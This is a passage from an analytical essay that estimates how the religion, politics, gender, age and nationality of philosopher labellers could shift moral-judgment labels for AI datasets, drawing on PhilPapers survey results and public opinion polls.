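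Another possible weakness is that many respondents chose to answer the abortion question. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives 1,122 answers to it, compared with 1,770 for the question on God. The volunteers do not seem to have distorted the result. Among respondents who had the question in their compulsory set and took a side, 86% also said "permissible".

In the 100 departments that Bourget and Chalmers used for comparison with their 2009 survey, theists make up about 14% of those who took a side on God. If theists and atheists there have the same views on abortion as they do elsewhere, then by the same calculation about 90% of that group would call it permissible, compared with 86% of the whole sample. Recruiting from prestigious departments would therefore slightly increase the existing bias.

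### Comparison with the public

The natural test of the reweighted figure is public opinion, but polls often ask what the law should be, while philosophers were asked what is permissible. PRRI, a US organisation that researches religion and public opinion, interviewed more than 22,000 adults in 2024. PRRI's *Abortion Views Across All 50 States* (2025) reports that nearly two-thirds support legal abortion in all or most cases. Baptist News Global's *63% of Americans support legal abortion in nearly all situations* gives the precise figures from the same interviews as 63% in favour and 34% opposed. Among those who took either side, 65% are in favour.

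The PRRI question differs from the philosophers' question in two ways, which probably skew the comparison in opposite directions. Someone can think an abortion is wrong without wanting to ban it, but few people would think it morally fine and still want to ban it, so support for legality overstates moral approval. But PRRI asked about abortion in general, while the philosophers considered a first-trimester abortion with no special circumstances. Some people who oppose late abortions would presumably accept early ones, so support might have been higher if PRRI had asked about the first trimester.

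Live Action, a campaign group that opposes abortion, cites a poll with closer wording. In it, 59% of nearly 22,000 Americans said a woman should be able to have a legal first-trimester abortion "under any circumstance, as a matter of choice". Live Action has an obvious interest in which polls it publicises, but this result is not far from PRRI's. The group also points out that support declined when other questions named specific circumstances, even though "any circumstance" already covers them. If people's answers change that easily with the wording, a gap of a few points between the public and a reweighted pool of philosophers is little evidence that their views differ.

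With these reservations, reweighting for religion seems to remove most of the difference between philosophers and US adults on early abortion. The current pool, at 86%, is 21 to 27 points above the two public figures. The reweighted pool, at 55% to 59%, ranges from level with the lower figure to ten points below the higher one. This does not prove that religion accounts for the whole gap. If a poll about the morality of early abortion found that only half of US adults approve, the reweighted philosophers would still be more permissive than the public.

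The gap with people elsewhere is probably wider. Craddock's *Pew Research survey reveals strong global opposition to abortion* describes an older Pew survey of 40,117 people in 40 countries that did ask about morality. In that survey, 56% called abortion morally unacceptable, and no country had a majority that called it acceptable. Craddock also wrote this article for Live Action, and the survey asked about abortion in general. Even so, 56% is far above the 13% of philosophers who call early abortion impermissible, and somewhat above the 41% to 45% in the reweighted pool. Labels that come close to US opinion after reweighting could therefore still be far from opinion in most other countries.

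### Are theist philosophers like other believers?

The reweighted figure predicts the public's views only if theist philosophers think about abortion as other believers do. But theist philosophers have kept their faith in a profession where about two-thirds of their colleagues are atheists, so they may be unusually committed to their religion or unusually good at defending it.

One piece of evidence suggests the two groups are similar. Pew Research Center's *Views about abortion among adults who believe in God with absolute certainty* reports that 42% of such adults in 2014 thought abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 53% thought it should be illegal. Excluding those who did not know, 44% favoured legality, the same as the first estimate for theist philosophers. The match is partly luck, because Pew's respondents were certain of God's existence, while the philosophers' figure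 includes people who only lean toward theism, and less certain believers are probably more permissive.

The more recent polls suggest that ordinary theists are somewhat more permissive than theist philosophers. Suppose again that 80% of US adults are theists, and that all of the other 20% want abortion to be legal. For total support to reach PRRI's 65%, at least 56% of theists must want it to be legal too. For Live Action's 59%, the minimum is 49%. Some non-theists are surely opposed, which raises both minimums. Theist philosophers, at 44% to 50%, are at or below these levels. The difference in wording might fully explain this, because the philosophers were asked whether abortion is permissible, not whether it should be legal. But giving theist philosophers more weight might also make the labels on abortion stricter than the views of the believers these philosophers are supposed to represent.

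Theist philosophers come from a narrow range of traditions. De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, describes the worry that the philosophy of religion reflects the beliefs of its practitioners, mainly Christian theists and a minority of scientific naturalists, and neglects a much richer variety of religious views. In the survey, 78% of philosophers of religion are theists, and these theists make up roughly three in ten of all theist respondents. Giving theists more weight would therefore also give more weight to the philosophy of religion and to whatever kind of Christianity is common in it.

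The survey cannot show how serious this problem is, because its question is just "God: theism or atheism?". A Catholic who holds that human life is sacred from conception and a Reform Jew who does not would give the same answer. So might a Muslim, a Hindu and someone who believes in a creator but rejects every organised religion. These differences matter for views on abortion. Baptist News Global reports that adherents of most faith traditions in the US say abortion should be legal in most or all cases, though some religious groups strongly oppose it. A pool could have the right proportion of theists and still contain no Muslims, or far too many conservative Catholics.

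A developer who wants to correct for religion would therefore do better to ask labellers which tradition they belong to and how important it is to them. The answers would help only if the pool contained enough people from each tradition. A group of 50 philosophers with the survey's proportions would include nine or ten theists, and perhaps nobody from several of the world's largest religions.

### Does belief in God explain the moral view?

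The obvious explanation for the correlation between theism and opposition to abortion is that some religions teach that abortion is wrong and their followers believe it. The influence could also go the other way, since a person who comes to think abortion is permissible may find it harder to remain in a church that condemns it. Or a traditional upbringing could produce both beliefs separately.

The other correlations suggest that views on abortion are part of a larger set of views. The view that abortion is permissible has a correlation of 0.43 with physicalism about the mind and −0.44 with libertarian free will. Its strongest correlation, −0.68, is with the view that a designer explains why the laws of physics allow life to exist. This is more plausibly because both questions pick out people with a firm religious outlook than because many philosophers derived their position on abortion from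 physics. The survey cannot show which part of that outlook produces the moral view.

Politics is the most important rival explanation. *Partisanship Rules Everything* (Religion in Public, 2020) examines party and education together in an analysis of abortion views in fourteen US religious groups, controlling for age, gender, race and income. As its title suggests, it gives party loyalty a central place. In the poll that Live Action cites, 82% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans supported legal first-trimester abortion on demand. That 50-point gap is about as large as the estimated 54-point gap between theist and atheist philosophers. If theist philosophers also tend to be conservative, politics may explain some of the gap among philosophers.

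Economic views cannot explain much of the association between theism and views on abortion. Support for capitalism is not paired with either one on the list of strongest correlations, so its correlation with each must be about 0.35 or weaker. If economic views were the only link between theism and views on abortion, the correlation between the two could be no stronger than about 0.35 × 0.35, or 0.12, but it is actually 0.65 in strength. This does not rule out social conservatism as an explanation. A philosopher may want to nationalise the railways and still hold traditional views about sex and the family, which one would expect to go with opposition to abortion.

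The gap between theists and atheists is the same whether religion, upbringing or politics produces it, so the cause matters little for predicting labels. But the cause does matter when a developer changes the pool of labellers. A developer might, for example, recruit more theists through a network of progressive clergy. If belief in God itself makes people oppose abortion, the new labellers should shift the labels about as far as the estimate predicts. If the real cause is social conservatism, they may hardly shift the labels at all, even though the pool would now contain the right share of theists.

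## Political leaning among philosophers

Politics may account for part of the shift in abortion labels that religion seems to cause. How large a political shift could be depends on how far philosophers' politics differ from other people's. The most detailed evidence is in *Ideological diversity, hostility, and discrimination in philosophy* (Peters, Honeycutt and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 794 people in the field. Peters and colleagues recruited them in June and July 2018 through PHILOS-L, an international philosophy mailing list. About 67% lived in Europe and 22% in North America. Graduate students made up 38% of the sample, professors of all ranks 29% and postdoctoral researchers 14%.

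### What "left-leaning" means in the survey

Participants placed themselves on a seven-point scale from "very left-leaning" to "very right-leaning", with "moderate" in the middle. Peters and colleagues avoided the words "liberal" and "conservative" because their meanings vary between countries. They cite research showing that people around the world associate the left with equality and state intervention in the economy, and the right with free markets. These shared meanings match only roughly, and a Swede who calls herself moderate may well support policies that many Americans would call left-wing.

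Because a person can be left-leaning on sexual morality and right-leaning on taxes, participants rated themselves separately on social or ethical issues and on economic ones. The following table combines the three left-leaning answers into one group and the three right-leaning answers into another.

| | Left | Moderate | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 74.8% | 11.0% | 14.2% |
| Social or ethical issues | 78.2% | 7.6% | 14.2% |
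| Economic issues | 72.7% | 9.5% | 17.8% |

Philosophers lean slightly further left on social issues than on economic ones. On a scale where 1 is very left-leaning, their averages are 2.55 for social issues and 2.77 for economic issues. These figures are recalculated from the published counts, and the article's text has the two averages reversed. The difference is small, so a developer should expect a similar skew whether the cases concern assisted dying or sweatshops.

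The skew varies between branches of philosophy. In continental philosophy, the tradition of thinkers such as Hegel and Foucault, 81% of participants leaned left and 11% right. In analytic philosophy, the more logic-centred tradition that dominates English-speaking departments, 72% leaned left and 16% right. Ethicists were close to the whole sample, with 78% leaning left and 14% right. Philosophy of religion was the exception, with 46% leaning left and 41% right, though only 61 participants worked in it. A developer who recruits theists from that field will probably change the pool's political balance as well as its religious one.

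The large number of students makes little difference, because 75% of graduate students leaned left and 14% leaned right, compared with 76% and 14% of professors.

### Other measures

Voter records also show a strong lean to the left. *Political Affiliations of American Philosophers, Political Scientists, and Other Academics* (Schwitzgebel, 2008) used professors' party registrations in California, Florida and North Carolina. Of 375 philosophers, 87.2% were Democrats and 7.7% Republicans. The figures were 82.7% and 12.4% for political scientists, and 75.4% and 22.9% for a random group from other departments. Among California voters who had stated a party, 54.3% were Democrats and 40.3% Republicans.

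Registration data don't depend on people answering a survey, but they are a crude measure, since a Marxist and a centrist may both register as Democrats. The records are also old and come from only three states. Peters and colleagues list three other registration studies, which found 5, 9 and 24 Democrats for every Republican among philosophers, while Schwitzgebel's ratio is about 11. Such ratios vary widely, in part because there are so few Republicans that adding or removing one or two can change the result considerably.

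Yaden and Anderson surveyed philosophers about their psychological traits and their views, and found that 84.4% were left of centre. Peters and colleagues found 75%, but the two samples differ in too many ways for the gap to mean much.

In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 53.0% of respondents accepted or leaned toward socialism when asked to choose between it and capitalism, and 29.5% accepted or leaned toward capitalism. On political philosophy, 44.0% favoured egalitarianism, which gives priority to equality, and 27.3% favoured communitarianism, which emphasises shared traditions and obligations. Only 13.4% favoured libertarianism, the view that the state should do little beyond protecting people's liberty and property. These answers do not clearly place respondents on the left or right, since an egalitarian may want a market economy with high taxes, and communitarians can be socialists or religious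 traditionalists.

The question on capitalism was optional for most of the respondents who answered it, and these volunteers seem to have made philosophers look less socialist than they are. Socialism leads capitalism by 50.5% to 28.1% when the total includes people who skipped the question. When Bourget and Chalmers counted only those for whom the question was compulsory, and corrected for gender and specialism, the lead grew from 22 points to about 31 (54.3% to 23.8%).

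### Comparison with the public

In 2022, 26% of Americans considered themselves liberal, 35% moderate and 36% conservative, according to Gallup figures quoted in *Shutting Conservatives out of the Academy*, a commentary critical of universities. The left's share among philosophers, as Peters and colleagues group them, is about 49 percentage points larger than the liberal share of the US public.

Which group is underrepresented in philosophy depends on who counts as a moderate. Almost 16% of the philosophers called themselves "somewhat left-leaning" and 7% "somewhat right-leaning". If a pollster had offered them only three answers, some would presumably have chosen "moderate". The second row of the following table shows the extreme case, counting all of them as moderates.

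| | Left or liberal | Moderate | Right or conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers, original grouping | 75% | 11% | 14% |
| Philosophers, "somewhat" counted as moderate | 59% | 34% | 7% |
| US public, 2022 | 26% | 35% | 36% |

In the first row, moderates are the most underrepresented group, at less than a third of their share of the public. In the second, moderates are as common as in the public, but the right has only about a fifth of its public share. A developer who wants to match a pool to US opinion should therefore ask labellers the same question that pollsters ask the public. The sample is also mostly European but is compared with the US public, so the skew relative to European publics might well be smaller.

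Newer data mostly cover professors of all subjects. Wisconsin Public Radio's *70% of UW-Madison Faculty Are Liberal, Survey Finds* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% of the professors who answered a survey at the University of Wisconsin–Madison were conservative. About 27% of the 2,388 invited responded. *Shutting Conservatives out of the Academy* also reports that Honeycutt, one of the researchers behind the philosophy survey, pooled answers from 6,895 US faculty in 2021–22 and found that 74.2% were liberal and 10.9% conservative. These figures are close to those for philosophers, so replacing philosophers with other academics would probably leave most of the political skew in place.

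Reason's *New Study Finds Average College Professor 'Only Slightly Less Left'* (2026) describes another recent study, commissioned by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group. The study scored professors by the voting records of the politicians they donated to, and placed the average donor just to the right of Bernie Sanders, the left-wing US senator. Professors who donate to politicians are unlikely to be typical of their colleagues, and one critic quoted by Reason calls both the professors and the colleges in the study unrepresentative. Reason also mentions an analysis of party registration at Yale that found one Republican in the philosophy faculty.

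*New study confirms the right — and the center — have nearly disappeared*, a defence of the FIRE study, concedes that surveys, party registration and donations are all imperfect measures, but argues that their agreement should persuade sceptics. This is a good argument that the skew is to the left, but it is less useful for estimating the size of the skew, because the measures for philosophers alone range from 75% on the left to 87% registered as Democrats.

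### Political views and moral views

Political skew shifts labels only where political views correlate with moral ones. In the PhilPapers Survey, philosophers who prefer capitalism are more likely to want to preserve existing gender categories rather than revise or eliminate them (a correlation of 0.38). They are also more likely to think race is biological (0.37). Either view could affect a label. For instance, a labeller who wants to preserve gender categories might judge differently whether a school should let a transgender girl use the girls' changing room.

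However, these correlations are between opinions, not between a trait and an opinion. The survey had no question about party or left-right position, so its results cannot show how much more common a moral view is among right-leaning philosophers. Preference for capitalism is a poor substitute, because a libertarian who wants to legalise all drugs would count as right-wing.

If we treat the preference for capitalism as a trait anyway, the formula used for theism gives a rough idea of the possible shift. Among philosophers who chose just one of the two systems, 35% chose capitalism. About 20% of those who answered the question on gender wanted to preserve the existing categories. With a correlation of 0.38, the association is

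0.38 × √(0.204 × 0.796) / √(0.35 × 0.65) ≈ 0.32,

which corresponds to about 41% of the capitalists and 9% of the socialists. In a target population that favoured capitalism by three to one, about 33% would then want to preserve gender categories, 13 points more than in the pool. The same calculation for the biological view of race gives a shift of about 12 points. Both are well below the estimated 27 to 31 points for religion and abortion, but a better measure of social conservatism might produce a larger shift.

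Party registration allows a separate estimate for abortion if we take the association from the public. In the poll that Live Action cites, the gap between Democrats and Republicans on legal first-trimester abortion was 50 points. Leaving out the smaller parties, 91.9% of Schwitzgebel's philosophers and 57.4% of California's voters were Democrats. The label shift relative to those voters would be

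(0.919 − 0.574) × 0.50 ≈ 0.17,

or 17 points. This assumes that philosophers think about abortion as other members of their party do. It also overlaps with the shift from religion, so the two cannot simply be added.

### Hostility, self-censorship and discrimination

Peters and colleagues asked participants how hostile their field was to their political beliefs, how often they kept those beliefs to themselves for fear of the consequences, and how often they thought colleagues would discriminate against them. The further right participants were, the more hostility they reported (a correlation of 0.47). The combined score ran from 1 to 5, with 3 meaning "moderately hostile" or "occasionally". The average was about 1.9 for left-leaning participants, 2.6 for moderates and 3.4 for right-leaning participants, calculated from the published overall average and the gaps between the groups.

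Participants were also more reluctant to defend their own arguments for right-leaning conclusions than for left-leaning ones, a moderately large difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. Left-leaning participants were only slightly more reluctant than others to defend right-leaning conclusions (a correlation of −0.09), and right-leaning participants were not noticeably more reluctant than others to defend left-leaning ones (a correlation of 0.06, which is not significant). Fear of colleagues' reactions fits this pattern better than the more innocent explanation that people double-check an argument when they dislike its conclusion. Fear would affect people on both sides, while double-checking should have made right-leaning philosophers noticeably more reluctant than others to defend left-leaning conclusions.

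The next table shows how many survey participants said they would, at least occasionally, mark down a paper or grant application with the opposite political perspective, hesitate to invite a speaker from the other side, or prefer a job candidate from their own side.

| | Left-leaning participants, against the right | Right-leaning participants, against the left |
|---|---|---|
| Paper under review | 32% | 20% |
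| Grant application | 42% | 23% |
| Symposium speaker | 38% | 12% |
| Job candidate | 56% | 46% |

The two sides differ least on hiring, but left-leaning participants outnumbered right-leaning ones by more than five to one, so a right-leaning candidate is far more likely to meet someone who would hold her politics against her. If the percentages hold for everyone surveyed, about 42% of the sample were left-leaning and would sometimes prefer the more left-leaning candidate, while about 6% or 7% were right-leaning and would sometimes prefer the more right-leaning one.

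About half of the participants said discrimination was "not at all justified", whether against the right (50.1%) or the left (54.9%). The further left participants were, the more justified they considered discrimination against the right (a correlation of −0.37). Leaning right did not correlate with considering discrimination against the left justified.

Some hostility came from within the left. Of the 231 participants who added comments, 76 said that right-leaning people or views were scarce or met with hostility. Another 28 said the same of the left, often of Marxists, anarchists or feminists, and 11 described pressure on moderate left-wingers from people further left. One participant had not felt comfortable supporting Hillary Clinton in the Democratic primary. "Left-leaning" therefore covers people who disagree sharply, and a pool that is 75% left-leaning may still contain few radicals.

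### From hostility to labels

Hostility could affect labels by changing who becomes a philosopher and who stays one. Clark (2020), in *Ideological Discrimination and Self-Censorship Among Philosophers and Beyond*, argues that hostility probably drives young conservatives away, since people prefer to avoid those who are hostile to them. She wrote this for Heterodox Academy, which campaigns for viewpoint diversity in universities, but she concedes that the survey cannot show whether discrimination explains conservatives' growing absence from academia.

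Schwitzgebel doubted that deliberate bias in hiring could explain philosophy's political skew, because job interviews rarely reveal a candidate's politics unless the candidate works on political philosophy. He thought a more likely cause was the values that lead people into academia, such as less respect for the pursuit of wealth. When a reader objected that interviewers can guess a candidate's politics from clothing and manner, he accepted that subtle cues might bias them.

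Whether conservatives were driven out of philosophy or never applied may greatly affect which conservatives remain, though it doesn't change the present skew. Peters and colleagues took comments in the survey to suggest that philosophers tolerate libertarian ideas about the minimum wage better than conservative ideas about social issues. If so, the right-leaning philosophers who remain may be right-wing mostly on economics, and giving them more weight would do little to represent members of the public whose conservatism concerns sex, family or religion. The survey slightly supports the idea that these philosophers lean right mostly on economics, since 17.8% of participants leaned right on economic issues and 14.2% on social ones, but the public might show a similar difference.

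Hostility could also change what labellers write. The label-shift formula assumes that each labeller gives her own view, but a labeller who fears her colleagues may not. This depends heavily on whether they can find out what she wrote. An anonymous contractor who picks the better of two answers risks very little. A philosopher who writes a rubric under her own name, or whose reviewer is a possible future employer, risks about as much as she would by publishing the same opinion.

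Suppose 14% of a pool of labellers is right-leaning, and 70% of this group and 20% of everyone else think a strict immigration policy is permissible. If everyone is honest, 27% of the labels will be "permissible". If three in ten of the people who hold this view hide it, the share will fall to about 19%. Left-leaning and moderate labellers account for nearly two-thirds of the lost labels because they far outnumber right-leaning labellers. So it matters that participants on both sides were reluctant to defend right-leaning conclusions. The developer can't correct the loss by recruiting more conservatives if the new recruits are equally cautious.

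### Objections to the hostility findings

The sample is self-selected and includes only about 7% of the mailing list's subscribers, although many of the others were administrative staff with no reason to answer. People with a grievance about politics in philosophy may have been especially keen to take part, which would inflate the reports of hostility and perhaps the share of right-leaning participants. Peters and colleagues reply that surveys with low response rates are often only slightly less accurate than others, and that their main results agree with earlier studies. This defends the political breakdown better than the level of hostility, because several other sources support the breakdown, while there is much less data to compare on hostility.

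In 2011 Yancey asked 160 US philosophers how knowing an applicant's party would affect their support for hiring that person, on a scale from 1 (greatly damage it) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (greatly enhance it). Peters and colleagues report that the average was 4.2 for Democrats and 3.7 for Republicans. This is a mild preference for Democrats.

The reports of hostility are also self-reports, and people may misjudge their colleagues. Participants further to the left more often expected colleagues to treat left-leaning work and people badly, even though left-leaning views are the majority. Right-leaning participants' fears have more support, because so many left-leaning participants said they would sometimes discriminate. The accuracy of these fears matters less for self-censorship, because a labeller who wrongly believes that an honest label would harm her career may still give a dishonest one.

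The discrimination was hypothetical, and the questions left participants to decide what "right-leaning" meant. One participant wrote that they would not invite a far-right speaker, but that this implied nothing about centre-right speakers. Peters and colleagues answer that an unbiased person would apply the same reading to both sides. That seems hasty, because "right-leaning" may bring fascists to mind more readily than "left-leaning" brings Stalinists to mind. "Occasionally" is also a low threshold, and the job question concerned two equally qualified candidates, so even participants who chose that answer may not be willing to reject a better-qualified candidate.

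The Wisconsin survey avoids part of this problem because it gave participants a specific statement. Each participant was randomly assigned a job candidate who had expressed either a conservative or a liberal view. According to Wisconsin Public Radio, 45% said they would be less likely to support a candidate who wanted to strictly limit immigration and deport people who are in the US illegally, while 7% said the same of one who wanted to let immigrants without legal status stay and become citizens. The choice was still hypothetical. Immigration also produced the strongest response, and even on this issue, as on others including abortion and transgender athletes, majorities said a candidate's view would not affect their decision.

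Selterman and Spitz Siddiqi (2026) argue in *Most Faculty Actually Value Viewpoint Diversity* that professors support intellectual pluralism more strongly than is commonly thought. The philosophers' answers partly support this. When asked how often philosophers should discuss political ideas where politics is relevant, they gave averages of 3.9 for right-leaning ideas and 4.0 for left-leaning ones, on a scale from 1 ("never") to 5 ("all the time"). But someone can want an idea discussed without wanting to defend it themselves. A developer could measure this reluctance by having a random half of the labellers sign their labels and comparing the two halves' verdicts.

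## Gender and age among philosophers

Some papers, such as *MoReBench*, report the gender and age of their labellers but not their religion or politics. How useful these figures are for judging bias in the labels depends on how far the labellers differ from the general population in gender and age, and how strongly those traits are associated with moral judgments.

### Women's share of the profession

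The respondents to the 2020 PhilPapers Survey included 1,365 men and 357 women. Nine others gave a different answer and 54 gave none. Women were about 21% of those who answered "male" or "female". Their share of the profession is higher, because women were less likely to respond. Dividing 21% by their response ratio of 0.77 gives about 27% of the philosophers invited. This figure is rough because Bourget and Chalmers had to use first names to guess the gender of the people they invited.

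Other counts of faculty give similar figures. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Profile of Philosophy Departments (HDS 3)*, women made up 27% of US philosophy faculty in autumn 2017. In the 2023 edition, *Philosophy Departments*, the organisers asked only about the gender of department chairs, because they decided that chairs should not assign a gender to their colleagues. Women were 23% of the chairs, the smallest share among 14 disciplines. The website *Tenured/tenure-track faculty women at 98 U.S. doctoral programs in philosophy* counts 256 women among 1,036 such faculty at 50 highly ranked programmes, or 25%.

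Women's share may be slightly higher in the UK. Times Higher Education reports that women made up 24% of permanent lecturing staff in 2011, and the British Philosophical Association's *New BPA / SWIP report* describes a 6% increase over the next ten years. If that means percentage points, women held about 30% of permanent posts by 2021.

Recent philosophy PhD graduates are less male than professors. *Women Earned 37% of U.S. Philosophy Doctorates in 2024* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) uses National Science Foundation data, which record every graduate as male or female. Women's share of doctorates stayed near 27% for about 25 years and began to rise in the late 2010s. The 2024 share of 37% is the highest, but single-year figures are noisy, and the share for 2020–2024 as a whole was 33%. About half of US adults are women, so women are underrepresented by about 17 percentage points among the 2020–2024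 graduates and by about 29 among the PhilPapers respondents.

The reason for the rise is unclear. If more women were simply choosing philosophy, doctorates should have risen about seven years after bachelor's degrees, but the two rose together. Schwitzgebel suggests that fewer women may be dropping out at both stages, though he thinks this explanation is less than 50% likely. If it is right, today's female graduates include women who would once have left the field, and they may not share the views of the women who answered in 2020.

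### Associations with moral views

Women in the survey were less likely than men to favour capitalism (a correlation of −0.19) and to consider eating meat (−0.16) and capital punishment (−0.15) permissible. In the trolley problem, they were also less likely to favour diverting a runaway trolley that would kill five people onto a side track where it would kill one (−0.13).

These correlations are weak, and even the first accounts for less than 4% of the variation in answers. The next table converts them into percentages with the formula used earlier for theism, leaving out "other" answers. The figures for men and women are estimates, not findings of the survey.

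| View | Men | Women | Current pool | Pool with half women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours capitalism | 40% | 17% | 35% | 28% |
| Eating meat is permissible | 56% | 36% | 52% | 46% |
| Capital punishment is permissible | 22% | 8% | 19% | 15% |
| Switch the trolley | 85% | 73% | 83% | 79% |

The gaps between men and women range from 12 to 22 points, even though the correlations are weak. Balancing the pool would change the labels by only four to seven points, because it would raise women's share by only 29 points. The estimated shift for religion and abortion was about 30 points, because both the gap in views and the skew were much larger. The gender gaps may be slightly exaggerated, for the same reason as the gap between theists and atheists.

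Women were also more likely to regard race and gender as social (0.16 for each), and less likely to want to preserve existing gender categories (−0.13) or to accept a human-centred environmental ethics (−0.16). Several of these views are common on the political left, so some of the association with gender may be political. If a developer had already balanced the pool's politics, balancing its gender might change even less.

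The survey has no question about sexual harassment, childcare or medical treatment during labour. Men and women may disagree more about such cases, because their experiences differ more, so the figures in the table may not be an upper limit.

### Capital punishment

Capital punishment is a useful example because balancing gender makes the labels less representative of the US public. Of the philosophers who took a side, 199 called it permissible and 843 impermissible, which puts the "permissible" share at 19.1%. With women at 20.7% of the pool, the association is approximately

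−0.15 × √(0.191 × 0.809) / √(0.207 × 0.793) ≈ −0.15,

so women are about 15 percentage points less likely than men to call it permissible. To produce the overall figure of 19%, about 22% of men and 8% of women must do so. In a pool with equal numbers of each, the share would be

0.5 × 0.22 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.15.

With majority votes of five labellers, the share of "permissible" verdicts would fall from about 5% to about 3%.

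Bourget and Chalmers's correction for gender and specialism also lowers the result, from 17.1% to 15.5% when the total includes skipped answers. It raises women's share only to their share of the invited philosophers, which is less than half. By the calculation above, that increase should lower the figure by a little under one point, so roughly half of the correction probably comes from specialism or from chance differences in the smaller sample used for it.

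Most US adults favour the death penalty for murder (60% in 2021, according to Pew Research Center's *Death penalty draws more Americans’ support online than in telephone surveys*), so the balanced pool would be further from the public than the current one. The surplus of men in philosophy makes the labels slightly more favourable to capital punishment, which partly offsets something else, perhaps politics, that makes them much less favourable. A developer who corrects only the surplus of men removes that offset. The same probably happens with eating meat, which most of the public presumably accepts.

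Adding women philosophers also does little to bring in the views of women in general. The Argument, a US magazine, asked 1,516 registered voters about the death penalty. Men were 11 points more supportive than women when the question mentioned only "serious crimes", close to the estimated 15-point gap among philosophers. But a larger share of women than men thought the death penalty should be an option for child sexual abuse (69% to 61%) and rape (56% to 50%).

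These questions concern the law, and the philosophers' question concerns permissibility, but this probably does not explain the whole difference between 69% and 8%. The voters' answers also suggest that the direction of a gender gap can depend on the case. A dataset that describes particular crimes might therefore shift in the opposite direction from one that asks about capital punishment in the abstract.

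### Do men and women have different intuitions?

Labellers often judge short, unfamiliar stories rather than policies on which they already have an opinion. Researchers disagree about whether men and women have different intuitions, or immediate judgements, about such stories. In *Gender and Philosophical Intuition*, Buckwalter and Stich reviewed experiments on people with little or no philosophical training and claimed that men and women often respond differently to standard thought experiments. They suspected that these differences help explain why so few women are in philosophy.

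Some of the reported differences were large. Starmans and Friedman tested a story in which a burglar replaces Peter's watch with an identical one while Peter is in the shower. Peter still believes, correctly, that there is a watch on his table. When asked whether he knows this, 71% of women but only 41% of men said yes.

Adleberg, Thompson and Nahmias (2014), in *Do men and women have different philosophical intuitions?*, tried to reproduce earlier findings of gender differences. FORRT's *Gender and Philosophical Intuition*, an entry in a database of replication studies, lists the attempt as a failed replication. Adleberg and colleagues concluded that differences in intuition were unlikely to play a significant part in driving women out of philosophy. The original results may have arisen by chance. If researchers run many small experiments comparing men with women, a few will show a difference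 even when none exists, and a review that collects those few will make gender seem important.

The debate later widened to other traits. Knobe (2021) reviewed the experiments and argued that intuitions are stable across demographic groups. Stich and Machery replied that he relied on a selective sample of studies and that the broader literature shows significant variation. Daily Nous' *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences* presents both sides. If Stich and Machery are right, this variation is important for labels, but it does not settle the question about gender, because intuitions could differ considerably between countries or age groups and hardly at all between men and women.

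The failed replication and the gender differences in the PhilPapers Survey can both be correct, partly because of sample size. Suppose that 85% of men and 73% of women would switch the trolley, as the estimates for philosophers suggest. An experiment with 100 men and 100 women would fail to find a statistically significant difference more than 40% of the time. The PhilPapers correlation for the trolley problem comes from 1,419 people, enough to detect a much smaller gap.

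The questions also differ in how much thought people have already given them. Someone who judges whether Peter knows there is a watch on his table has probably never considered the matter before, while her view of capital punishment or eating meat may reflect years of argument, her politics and what her friends think. Those influences could differ between men and women even if their immediate reactions to a new story are alike. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the trolley problem is also a thought experiment and answers to it still correlate with gender, though that correlation is the weakest of the four in the table.

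Finally, the experiments tested people with little or no training, while the survey covered professional philosophers. Male and female philosophers could differ because of who stays in the field or which subjects they work on, even if men and women in general do not. If Buckwalter and Stich were right, selection might make philosophers more alike, since women who disagreed with their teachers' intuitions would tend to leave. Women philosophers' labels would then understate how far women in general disagree with men. The failed replication makes this less of a concern for thought experiments, but it does not rule out the same process for moral and political opinions.

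### Age

The most common decade of birth among the PhilPapers respondents was the 1970s, followed by the 1980s and the 1960s. Age is more strongly associated than gender with at least one moral view. Philosophers born later are more likely to favour veganism (a correlation of 0.27) and less likely to think eating meat is permissible (−0.24). They are also more likely to hold that race is social (0.19) and less likely to hold that gender is biological (−0.19). For instance, a labeller who regards race as social may be more suspicious of a doctor who adjusts a patient's treatment according to race.

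A rough calculation shows how much age could affect labels on animals. Suppose that respondents' birth years have a standard deviation of about 13 years, which seems plausible from the published decades. About 20% of those who took a position on eating animals favoured veganism. A correlation of 0.27 then means that support for veganism rises by about eight percentage points for each later decade of birth:

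0.27 × √(0.20 × 0.80) / 13 ≈ 0.008 per year.

The *MoReBench* experts, with an average age of 39 in 2025, were born about 14 years later than a typical respondent to the survey. If they follow the same trend, about 32% of them favour veganism, 12 points more than in the survey, and about 39% think eating meat is permissible, compared with 52% in the survey. That difference of about 13 points is roughly twice the effect of raising women's share of the pool to half.

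Labellers may well be younger still, because graduate students and recent PhDs have more reason than professors to label cases for a fee. Such a pool would also contain more women, which would lower support for eating meat by about another two points. But the survey covered faculty, so any estimate for students assumes that the trend continues among people too young to have been included.

The age difference could reflect a lasting change between generations, or philosophers could become more tolerant of meat as they get older. The 2009 survey had no question about eating animals, so there is no direct comparison. On the questions in both surveys, though, Bourget and Chalmers found that most answers shifted by less than two points among people who responded both times. This suggests that philosophers rarely change their minds, and that young labellers' views on animals are more likely to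 spread through the profession than to fade with age.

Younger philosophers do not seem to be more radical on everything. Abortion, capital punishment and preference for capitalism are all absent from the list of answers most strongly correlated with year of birth, which includes correlations as low as 0.11. In the survey by Peters and colleagues, graduate students leaned left about as often as professors did. A developer who replaced professors with doctoral students should therefore expect a clear change in labels on factory farming, but probably little change on abortion or the death penalty.

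## Language, country and philosophical tradition

Nearly all of the *MoReBench* experts came from five English-speaking countries. Calling such a group "Anglophone" can refer to where the philosophers work, the language they publish in or the tradition they trained in. A philosopher in Seoul with a doctorate from Michigan may publish only in English and work on the same problems as her former classmates. A scholar of Confucius in Toronto works in an English-speaking country but may bring quite different ideas to a case about a son's duties. A developer who looks only at labellers' countries would count the philosopher in Seoul as a source of diversity and overlook the one in Toronto.

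### The composition of the PhilPapers sample

In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 1,431 respondents, about 80% of those who named a country, worked in the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand or Ireland. More than half worked in the US alone. Nationals of the six countries made up a slightly smaller share, 76%. Of the respondents who said where they took their doctorate, at least 89% named an English-speaking country. About 30% left that question blank, so the comparison with where respondents work is rough, but it suggests that many philosophers who work elsewhere trained in English-speaking departments.

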